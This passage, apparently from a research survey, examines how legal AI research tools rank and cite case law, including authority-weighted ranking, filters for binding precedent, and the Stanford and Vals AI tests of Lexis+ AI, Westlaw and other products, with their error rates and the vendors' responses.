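The system first rescales each of the three numbers so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Users set the weights, which add up to 1. Ho and colleagues suggest that an expert might favour citations and court rank in a dispute with many appellate decisions, and textual similarity in an unusual one. The system can also add some of the cases that the top results cite. The language model then analyses each retrieved case factor by factor and combines the analyses into an answer.

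PageRank has a known bias towards older items, as the three-opinion example shows. *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that most copyright scholars consider very important, scores low because few courts have had time to cite it. Researchers who rank scientific papers face the same problem and have developed corrections. *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance* (2020) describes CiteRank, in which the imaginary reader starts more often from recent items. The best time scale was 2.6 years for one set of physics papers and 7.6 years for patents, so case law would need its own time scale. *Network-based ranking in social systems* (2020) describes another method that rescales the scores so that old and new items have the same average and spread. Ho and colleagues leave such adjustments to future work.

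Two other weaknesses would remain. PageRank counts a citation the same way whether the citing court follows the earlier case or rejects it, and the link types Ho and colleagues list for their database include "cited" but not "overruled". In such a network, the 2012 *Lewis* opinion would raise *Monette*'s score even though it overruled *Monette*. Cases can also be heavily cited for reasons that have little to do with the user's question. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that many of the most cited cases in a Dutch network concern procedure. Ho and colleagues largely avoid this problem by including only fair use cases, but a general search engine can't limit itself that way.

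### What the fair use test measured

Ho and colleagues tried the system on 20 unresolved copyright complaints. They ran it once with all the weight on text and once with the weight split equally among the three terms. With equal weights, the average PageRank of the retrieved opinions rose from 0.026 to 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their average textual similarity fell from 0.753 to 0.521.

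The rise is nearly automatic, since a score that includes citations will favor cases with more of them. The fall is more informative because it measures how much was lost through the change, which was a lot. Nobody measured whether the answers got better. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off could make the fair use analysis worse, and they had not yet tested the citation and court terms separately or run a user study. A stronger test would take disputes that courts have already decided, remove the rulings from the collection, and ask copyright lawyers to grade the answers from both settings without knowing which was which.

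The design is still reasonable for fair use cases. A few landmark Supreme Court decisions, such as *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, have the highest PageRank scores, while most trial court decisions score very low. The citation term therefore probably acts as a bonus for the landmarks. Fair use is a question of federal law, on which the Supreme Court binds every court in the country, so a famous case is often binding too. On most questions, however, the courts of appeals have the last word in practice, and a famous decision from one of them may not bind courts in other circuits.

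### A famous case, a foreign case and a binding one

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio searches for authority on a question of federal law, and the system gives text a weight of 0.6, citations 0.2 and court rank 0.2. The search finds three cases, all invented for this example.

| Case | Text | Citation | Court | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, overruled | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Ninth Circuit, good law | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
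| Sixth Circuit, good law | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The Sixth Circuit case, for instance, scores 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.58. It ranks last of the three, though it is the only one that an Ohio federal judge must follow. The top-ranked case has been overruled and has no force. It would have ranked second on text alone, so the authority terms made the ranking worse.

The overruled case beats the Sixth Circuit case on all three numbers, so it will score higher whatever the weights are. The formula doesn't include which court is hearing the dispute, and binding force depends on that court as well as on the case. The Ninth Circuit decision binds a federal trial judge in Los Angeles but not one in Cleveland, yet its citation and court scores are the same in both cities.

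A designer could add the missing information to the score as further terms. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a score that adds points for a matching jurisdiction and deducts them for adverse treatment. In the example, the deduction for an overruling would have to exceed 0.25 to push the Supreme Court case below the Sixth Circuit one. It would have to be larger in a search where the overruled case matched the query text more closely, and a deduction large enough for every search would in effect filter out overruled cases.

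### Filtering before ranking

Sarker also describes the filter, which lets a document into the ranking only if it applies in the jurisdiction, was in effect on the relevant date, has not lost its force since and comes from a high enough class of source. The system then ranks the remaining documents by similarity. In the Ohio example, only the Sixth Circuit case passes the filter, so its low score no longer matters. Sarker's paper is conceptual and concerns business compliance, and its only test is a simulation with synthetic decisions.

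To build such a filter for case law, a programmer needs an exact definition of a binding decision. Di Florio and colleagues provide one. An earlier case *p* is potentially binding on a new case *n* if it meets three conditions:

- *p* is relevant to *n*;
- a court decided *p* strictly before *n*;
- the court that decided *p* has binding authority over the court hearing *n*.

The last condition comes from a table showing which courts bind which others. "Strictly before" can exclude decisions from the same day or the same week, since a court can't follow reasons that nobody has published.

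A potentially binding case can lose its force in two ways. The first is overruling, which the model assumes whenever a later court with the power to overrule decides a relevant case the other way. A higher court has this power, and so does the same court if its own decisions don't bind it. The second is that the case was decided *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care"), meaning that it went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so. A court may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but not those of a higher court. A *per incuriam* decision also cannot overrule anything, so a case that it seemed to overrule regains its force. A program therefore has to trace a chain of earlier decisions before it can classify the latest one. If binding cases still conflict, the decision of the highest court prevails, or the most recent decision if they come from the same court.

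Di Florio and colleagues work through an example with six earlier cases, all relevant to a dispute in the English High Court. Four were decided for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. Two of the six come from county courts, whose decisions are not binding precedent. The UK Supreme Court overruled a third, and a fourth departed from Supreme Court precedent without the power to do so. That leaves one binding case for each side, and the defendant's comes from the higher court, so the defendant must win even though a simple count favours the plaintiff.

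The definition follows the courts of England and Wales, so it needs some changes for American courts. A Sixth Circuit panel cannot overrule an earlier panel but the full court can, so the table has to list panels and the full court as separate levels. The rule for conflicts is also wrong when two panels of the same circuit disagree. Under the model, a trial judge in Cleveland would follow the later panel, but under the law of the circuit the first published decision should normally control.

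Under this definition, a later decision can overrule an earlier one without mentioning it, which would be very useful to American lawyers. The panel decisions that had followed *Monette* on the ADA, for example, would lose their force at the same moment as *Monette*. But the definition depends on which cases are "relevant", and Di Florio and colleagues deliberately leave open how to establish that, so someone still has to decide that two cases raise the same question. That is hard to automate, and text matching does it imperfectly. The model also records only one outcome per case, for the plaintiff or the defendant, which is too coarse for a partial overruling like that of *Maddox*.

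Any filter also depends on its data. If a designer takes the validity field from a citator's red flags, *Maddox* could disappear from searches about the Rehabilitation Act, where it is still good law. A lawyer would have no way to notice that it was missing, whereas a wrong flag at least appears next to the case. A filter for binding opinions would also hide unpublished ones, which are the great majority and may include the case with the closest facts.

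A strict filter does the most harm when no binding case exists. Sarker's system would then report that it has an insufficient basis for an answer. That is sensible for an automated compliance decision, but in court the judge still has to rule and the lawyers still have to argue. The Ninth Circuit case would be the best authority available, and the filter would have removed it. Even when a binding case favors the other side, a lawyer may need the non-binding cases, as the *Lewis* litigation showed.

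A sensible compromise is to sort the results by the same fields without deleting any. Binding cases would come first and persuasive ones next, under their own heading. Overruled cases would come last, each with a link to the decision that overruled it.

### Authority in systems built for other countries

LawCompass, a Chinese research assistant, sorts its results in roughly this way, grouping statutes by their place in the legal hierarchy and cases by how much weight Chinese practice gives them as references (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *LawCompass*). Within each level, it keeps the original search order. This risks putting a barely relevant case from a high level ahead of a very close match from a lower one. Two annotators with legal backgrounds judged the top five results for 20 queries and found 79 percent relevant, against 76 percent for a search using only the user's original wording.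 That comparison tested how LawCompass rewrites queries, and the sorting by authority was not tested separately.

Legal-R1, another Chinese system, retrieves criminal judgments and gives a weight of 1.1 to cases from high people's courts, 1.05 to those from intermediate courts and 1.0 to the rest (Pang, Han and colleagues, *Legal-R1*, 2026). It combines a normalized version of this weight with relevance, then subtracts points from cases whose sentences are similar to those already chosen, so that the user sees a range of outcomes. This mild preference for higher courts suits China, where courts generally treat earlier judgments as guidance, better than it would suit Ohio. The full reranking step raised the trained system's average score on two Chinese legal benchmarks from 59.55 to 60.28, but lowered the untrained version's from 55.91 to 54.67. Pang and colleagues did not test the court weights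 alone, so how much the weights contributed to either change is unknown.

The clearest figure for how much an authority signal helps comes from an entry in COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing. The competition gives teams Canadian Federal Court decisions with the citations removed and asks which cases the court had cited. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the entry, which learned from 2,001 examples how to weigh 34 features. Adding the three features based on citation counts raised the F1 score on development data by 1.12 points, from 29.37 to 30.49 percent. A simple filter that removed the query case and any later cases added 2.7 points. The entry came 11th of 54, with an F1 score of 31.4 percent against the winner's 42.2.

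A good result on this task isn't evidence that a system can find binding law, since courts cite many cases that don't bind them. The test is also somewhat circular, because if "relevant" means "cited", a case that many courts cite is more likely to count as relevant, whatever it says.

Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, tested whether citation counts improve keyword search in two large collections. For the European Court of Human Rights, adding citation counts raised the share of cited cases found in the first 1,000 results from 62.3 to 70.9 percent. For 1.84 million US federal opinions, the best weight for citation counts was zero, though only by a margin of one query in 2,000. Citation counts were much less useful for finding the right case in the US collection than in the European one.

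Liu and colleagues had more success with the words that later courts use when they cite a case. Searching these passages together with the opinions raised the share to 79.6 percent for the European court and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for the US collection. This makes sense because a later judge often sums up in a sentence what an earlier court took many pages to explain. The same sentence may also contain the word "overruled", which a citation count leaves out.

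They also found that many earlier tests could be distorted by mistakenly including citations made after the case being tested. A researcher testing a search engine on an old case has to hide these later citations, because no lawyer could have seen them at the time. Without this step, 14.9 percent of the apparent gain on the European validation data came from citations dated on or after the day of the query.

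### What vendors disclose

The companies whose products most American lawyers use disclose far less about how they rank cases. Library Innovation Lab (2023), a group at Harvard Law School, summarized what was known at the time. Westlaw used machine learning along with citations, treatment history, key numbers (its system of legal topics) and other factors. Lexis Advance ranked cases by how often and how close together the search terms appeared, whether the query contained a case name, and a quality it called "landmarkness". Fastcase used sixteen factors.

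These lists name the ranking factors but not how much each one counts. Treatment history is the factor closest to validity, but a lawyer can't tell from the list whether an overruled case drops two places or two hundred. "Landmarkness" sounds like the citation term in the fair use system, and if it works similarly, it could have similar faults. Lawyers can at least restrict a search to a jurisdiction themselves.

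A few smaller products have let users adjust the ranking. The desktop version of CaseFinder, a Virginia research service, had sliders for hit density, age, "precedence" and "enhanced precedence", according to the legal news site Above the Law. Fastcase later added a similar feature. Mart, who also compared the citators, argued that researchers do better work when they know roughly what an algorithm ranks highly. Sliders give them some of that knowledge. Judging by their names, though, none of CaseFinder's four sliders depends on which court will hear the case.

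## The Stanford test of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, and later tests

Companies disclose little about how their AI research tools choose cases, so outsiders have to judge the tools by their answers. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, a team of six from Stanford and Yale, tested products from the two largest legal publishers this way. Matthew Dahl, one of the six, had earlier led a study of general chatbots, but nobody had systematically tested the tools that law firms were buying.

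In advertising for those tools, LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations through checks that kept answers "grounded in good law". Neither company had published evidence for these claims.

The team tested three products that use RAG. Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis' cases, statutes and treatises. AI-Assisted Research, part of Westlaw, searches Westlaw's cases and statutes together with its editors' notes and KeyCite markers. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only the practical guides that the company's lawyers write. For comparison, the team asked GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model, the same questions without giving it a database.

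### The questions and the grades

The test had 202 questions in four groups:

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, does the ADA require employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
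| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named 1994 decision? |

The team publicly registered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that nobody could suspect it of keeping only those that made the products look bad. It later reworded a few, and excluding those lowers each product's hallucination rate by one or two percentage points and GPT-4's by four. The team ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 by 22 April, and on Westlaw's tool in the last week of May.

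The graders checked every answer by hand, first for correctness. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. A true but partial answer counted as correct. They then checked whether the citations in the correct answers supported them. If the question is whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, an answer that says yes and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognized that right, is grounded. The same answer is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

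The Stanford test classed an answer as accurate if it was both correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. It counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

These definitions cover errors of authority as well as invented facts. If a tool answers a question about Ohio law correctly but relies on a decision that applies only in California, the answer is misgrounded. Computer scientists would usually call that answer grounded, because it matches the document the model received.

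Three people did the first round of grading. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers without seeing the earlier grades and reached the same result on 41 of them (85.4 percent). Some of this agreement would occur by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

The study's graders disagreed on one answer in seven, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77. These figures imply that graders assigning the same mix of results at random would have agreed about 37 percent of the time. A kappa of 0.77 is substantial agreement for legal judgments, but the graders still disagreed often enough that differences of a few points between products mean little.

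### How the products scored

The counts in the study's appendix give these rates:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI was clearly the best. Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left most questions without a full answer. When they did answer, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool were both about as unreliable as GPT-4. GPT-4 also gave a larger number of accurate answers than either of these Thomson Reuters products. The researchers had told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge, which probably increased both its accurate and its hallucinated answers.

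Three of the smaller tasks bear directly on authority. In one, the question was how a Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one, for example by following, distinguishing or overruling it. The other two asked for the law of a particular circuit on a point where the circuits disagree, and for circuit law that had recently changed. These are the numbers of accurate answers:

| Task | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
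|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of an earlier decision | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Circuit splits | 19 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Recent changes in circuit law | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first row is the most surprising because both publishers own the answers. The researchers took the questions from a Shepard's dataset, yet Lexis+ AI got only 8 of the 20 right and hallucinated on another 8. Westlaw's tool, which had KeyCite markers in its collection, got 2 right, gave incomplete answers to 13, and hallucinated on 5. A lawyer could have looked up each of these treatments in a citator in a minute or so. The sample is small, and any wrong labels in the Shepard's data could have affected the grading, but a few wrong labels would not explain why Westlaw's tool scored so low.

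### Errors of authority

The worst mistakes got the hierarchy of courts backwards. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that *Davis v. State* had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*. *Millbrook* is a 2013 US Supreme Court decision on federal law. *Davis* is a 2017 Nebraska Supreme Court decision that did not cite *Millbrook*, and the Nebraska court had no power to reverse it. A lawyer would probably spot this error at a glance, but a person without legal training might miss it.

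Other errors are much harder to notice. In a dispute over interest on client money held in lawyers' pooled accounts, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that using the interest for charity was automatically a "taking" of the clients' property under the Fifth Amendment. The full court overruled the panel and applied a case-by-case test instead. Westlaw's tool named the right case and court but gave the panel's rule as the Ninth Circuit's holding. An answer that gave the 2011 *Lewis* ruling as the law of the Sixth Circuit would contain the same error.

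Lexis+ AI made a different kind of mistake with *Arturo D.*, a California decision that let police search a car without a warrant when the driver couldn't produce the required documents. The answer presented this as the current rule and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* The link worked, and *Lopez* was good law and discussed the rule at length, so a quick check would have found nothing wrong. Better retrieval would not have helped, because the system had already found the overruling opinion and the model misstated the law when it wrote an answer from it.

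An answer can also rest on an overruled case that it doesn't cite. When asked which standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, and courts now use a test that is much easier for a state to pass. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* test. *Reynolds* was still good law and had a positive Shepard's symbol in the list of sources, so the citator made the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

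The researchers had asked this question in a trial run, so the error isn't part of the 17 percent. But the main test included a similar question, and Ask Practical Law AI also answered it with the undue burden standard. It cited three guides that all discussed the overruling, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Lexis+ AI's answer about retaliation claims under the Family and Medical Leave Act resembles the *Lewis* dispute. The question was how closely an employee in the Eleventh Circuit must link a dismissal to having taken leave. The answer said the circuit had not settled the matter, because some courts required proof that the dismissal would not have happened without the leave, while others required only that the leave was a motivating factor. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, a recent Eleventh Circuit decision, for the stricter test and two older trial court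 rulings for the other. All three cases exist, and the disagreement between courts was real. But *Lapham* was controlling authority that the trial court rulings could not override, so a lawyer who trusted the answer would have wrongly told the client that the question was still open.

The tools also misread individual opinions. In four of the ten Westlaw examples that Magesh and colleagues print, the answer gave the opposite of what the court held. In another, Westlaw credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the opinion only described an announcement by the game's owner. Lexis+ AI cited a Missouri decision for a state law against sleeping on public land without mentioning that the decision had struck the law down.

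When asked for some notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but unpublished decision by a different judge. The search probably matched the word "judge" and the name "Luther", which was also the plaintiff's surname. The citation was real and linked, so it met LexisNexis' promise in a literal sense.

### A claim with its case removed

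The researchers also repeatedly found that Westlaw's tool took statements from overruled or reversed cases without giving a citation, which made the errors harder to catch. In their graded sample, they never saw the tool cite a case with a red KeyCite flag, though it sometimes discussed such cases.

One question concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for a remedy such as an injunction also decide related claims for money. The answer stated the rule correctly and cited a source, but then added an exception without a citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, in a 2003 Missouri appeals court opinion. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that opinion on the same point in 2004.

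Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes its answer first, then adds citations in a second step that leaves out any case with a red flag. They could not confirm this because outsiders can't see how the product works. If they are right, this apparent safeguard kept the bad law in the answer but removed the citation a lawyer could have clicked on to find the red flag. Without a citation, the statement also looks like background knowledge that needs no source.

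A filter for overruled cases therefore has to run before the model writes anything, but partial overrulings like that of *Maddox* would still cause problems.

### Where the errors came from

All three products list the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare the documents with the answers and infer what had gone wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. A hallucination can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

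| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means that the search missed the best sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Inapplicable authority means that the answer relied on a source that was from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerned the wrong statute, or was no longer in force. Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. A reasoning error means that the model misread a text it was given, as in the Second Life answer.

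Inapplicable authority contributed to 23 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations and 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's, but Westlaw produced many more hallucinations overall. Measured against all 202 questions, the rates of wrong answers involving inapplicable authority were similar, at roughly 6 percent for Lexis+ AI, 8 percent for Westlaw and 6 percent for Ask Practical Law AI. Reasoning errors account for most of the gap in hallucination rates between the two main products. They occurred on about 5 percent of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 20 percent for Westlaw, whose tool often found good sources but misread them. Each figure for inapplicable authority rests on only about a dozen answers, so small differences between the products could be due to chance.

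The tools did well on the false premise questions and rarely agreed with the user's mistakes. Lexis+ AI, for instance, corrected a question that overlooked a change Congress had made to a time limit. Ask Practical Law AI was the only tool that usually refused to answer these questions.

### The publishers' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's own tool. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who oversaw Practical Law, objected that the company had not built the product for researching cases and statutes and had designed it to decline such questions. Her objection reasonably explains the product's many incomplete answers, but not the 34 questions it answered wrongly instead of declining.

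The researchers wanted to test Westlaw's tool from the start, but Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access. Colbert wrote that the company provided access in the days before publication, while the researchers say it did so after the first release. LawNext pointed out in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the first version also mistakenly judged Ask Practical Law AI against a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", which was about the Westlaw tool. The team then tested the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated on a third of the questions.

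Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded to the updated study for Thomson Reuters. He said the product was about 90 percent accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the study found lower accuracy because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

The researchers say they chose hard topics, such as circuit splits and recent changes in the law, because lawyers need research most where the law is unsettled. They did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. But the difficulty of the questions only partly explains the errors, since Westlaw's tool also hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four fair use factors. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of these 20, and GPT-4, with no database, hallucinated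 on one.

The strict grading probably explains more. One false sentence in a long and mostly correct answer counted as a hallucination, and Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A senior lawyer at Thomson Reuters might well have passed some of these answers. But length alone doesn't seem to explain why Westlaw's answers were almost twice as likely as Lexis+ AI's to contain an error, since they were only about 60 percent longer. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades, so nobody outside the company can check the 90 percent figure.

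Dahn also argued that users can usually spot an inaccurate answer quickly by checking its references and using KeyCite. That would work for a cited case with a red flag, but it would not have worked for the Missouri exception, which had no citation. Checking *Reynolds* alone would not have revealed the problem with *Casey* either. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. The study's broad definition does make that misunderstanding easy, since very few of the errors it describes are invented cases.

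LexisNexis' reply turned on the same word. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Legal Dive that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. "Linked", he explained, means that the user can open the source through a hyperlink, and a citation without a link is one that the system could not validate. This is a useful safeguard against made-up cases. A working link to *Lopez* is no protection against a wrong account of *Arturo D.*

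LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing. Its post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* highlighted its lead over Ask Practical Law AI and said the promise to customers was "not perfection". Both that post and Pfeifer mentioned a new version that addressed many of the problems, released in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the old one. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, most legal tech companies have since moved away from promising that their tools don't hallucinate.

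With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and six or seven for Westlaw's. That is precise enough to rank the two products as of spring 2024, but not to establish their exact rates. The rates are also of little use for judging the products today, because the Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer reasoning errors, which were Westlaw's main weakness. Whether they also choose the right authority depends partly on the data each company gives them about courts and about how later cases treated a decision.

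### Vals AI's test of legal research

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published the next large comparison on 16 October 2025. The comparison, *VLAIR*, covers three specialist research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025, and at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each one without knowing where it came from.

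Accuracy made up 50 percent of the score, authoritativeness 40 percent and presentation 10 percent. The scale for authoritativeness is a rare attempt to measure how good a tool's sources are:

- 3 points: the response cites the sources in the model answer, with at most small errors of form.
- 2 points: the sources are relevant and valid but weaker, for example because they come from a lower court or a jurisdiction that doesn't bind, or because they include superseded law.
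- 1 point: some of the right sources are there, but other citations don't support the answer, or a statement lacks a citation that it clearly needs.
- 0 points: there are no citations, or none that support the answer.

The three legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for authoritativeness, on a 100-point scale. Accuracy was almost the same, at 78 to 81 percent for the legal tools and 80 percent for ChatGPT. Overall, the four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The legal tools' advantage over ChatGPT was therefore in their sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only when a question needed very recent information, because it could search the whole web.

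The lawyers' score partly reflects their shorter answers, which often left out parts of the model answer. They scored 18 percent on whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organizations because they cited the statute and one weak case without explaining the exceptions. They scored 100 percent on a California securities question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker", while the AI products scored between 3 and 80 percent. Some of the products mistook it for a question about real estate.

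These results do not prove that research tools improved between 2024 and 2025, because the tests used different questions and grading standards and had no commercial products in common. Under Vals AI's scale, an answer about Ohio law that relied on a Ninth Circuit decision could keep two of its three points for authoritativeness. The Stanford graders would have called the same answer misgrounded and therefore hallucinated.

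Vals AI also made the task easier by including an instruction such as "Search federal case law" with each question, so the tools did not have to work out which body of law applied. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT did as well on these as on the other questions. A lawyer comparing the rule in several circuits can expect more mistakes than the overall scores indicate.

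The biggest gap in the report is that none of the market leaders appeared, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vals AI lets a company withdraw its product before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Companies with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well legal research tools perform overall. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

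An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, did include better-known tools. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), it covered Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver on tasks such as summarizing documents and comparing drafts, but did not test legal research.

### What is known about the products now on sale

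LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have replaced or renamed the tools in the Stanford study. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) dates LexisNexis' Protégé to January 2025 and the release of CoCounsel for Westlaw to August 2025, and warns against applying the study's hallucination rates to either.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) independently tested newer tools from both publishers, but on statutes rather than case law. It examined features that survey the law of all fifty states at once. The team, also at Stanford, turned the US Department of Labor's tables of state unemployment insurance law into 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The department's attorneys spend over six months each year compiling the tables, which served as the answer key.

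Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 percent of the time, and the Protégé tool in Lexis+ AI was right 64 percent of the time. Westlaw found 91 percent of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so a lawyer using it would have had to weed out many false leads. Lexis+ AI was right in 69 percent of its "yes" answers but found only 29 percent of the laws, so a lawyer using it would have missed most of the relevant states.

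The comparison was somewhat uneven. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background that Lexis+ AI received in full. They also compared both products with STARA, a system that Stanford researchers had built, which scored 83 percent. When they checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, they found that 135 were real laws that the Department of Labor had missed, which raised STARA's score to 92 percent. They rechecked the commercial products' answers for only three question types. In that check, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were correct, so the published scores for the two products are probably somewhat too low.

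For 24 of the questions, the team also asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

Some of STARA's remaining errors resemble the problem with overruled cases. For example, STARA reported as Michigan's method a formula that is still in the state's code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. But the test did not require any tool to rank one court's decision above another's.

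Thomson Reuters (2026) reported in July that models with access to Westlaw and Practical Law gave more complete and better supported answers than leading models with open access to the web. The company's own experts wrote the 53 questions, and language models scored the answers. To measure support, the test compares the claims in an answer with the sources cited for them. This check is useful, but unless it also covers how later cases treated the cited ones, it would pass an answer that cites *Monette* for the sole-cause rule.

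Researchers can also test a tool by measuring the work people produce with it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes a randomized trial from late 2024, in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, with a general OpenAI model that had no legal database, or with no AI. Students using Vincent AI worked much faster than those without AI and made about as many hallucination errors. Students using the general model produced better analysis but more hallucinations. The trial is encouraging for lawyers who check a tool's output, but it doesn't show how often Vincent AI itself chose the wrong authority.

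Reports from users suggest that the 2024 versions did not eliminate the old problems. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with public defenders, one defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the claims they are cited for. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a law office had prepared with CoCounsel. Neither report shows how common such errors are.

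As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent test of how well Protégé, CoCounsel or Harvey finds, cites and ranks case law. Harvey's published test covered other tasks. Vincent AI was tested in the student trial, but its handling of authority has not been measured separately. The scores for Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage date from July 2025 and may not describe their current products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds the same pattern across legal AI, where studies come out slowly, measure different tasks and test products that soon change.

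Repeating the Stanford test on the current products would be the quickest way to fill the gap. Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their questions from the public release so that developers could not train on them. But the publishers have already received every question, because the researchers had to type them into the products to run the test. A new test would also need new questions, including some about decisions that courts have overruled since 2024.

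## Language models asked whether a precedent was overruled

Lexis+ AI searched successfully but got *Arturo D.* wrong when it wrote its answer. A test of a whole product can rarely isolate the writing step, because the search, the filters and the model all affect the result. In two experiments published in late 2025, researchers skipped the search, gave language models all or part of a later opinion, and asked how it had affected an earlier case.

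### 236 overrulings by the Supreme Court

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* In each pair, the later decision overruled the earlier one. The pairs come from a list in the Constitution Annotated, a Congressional Research Service reference work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list includes a case only if a majority of the Court explicitly overruled it.

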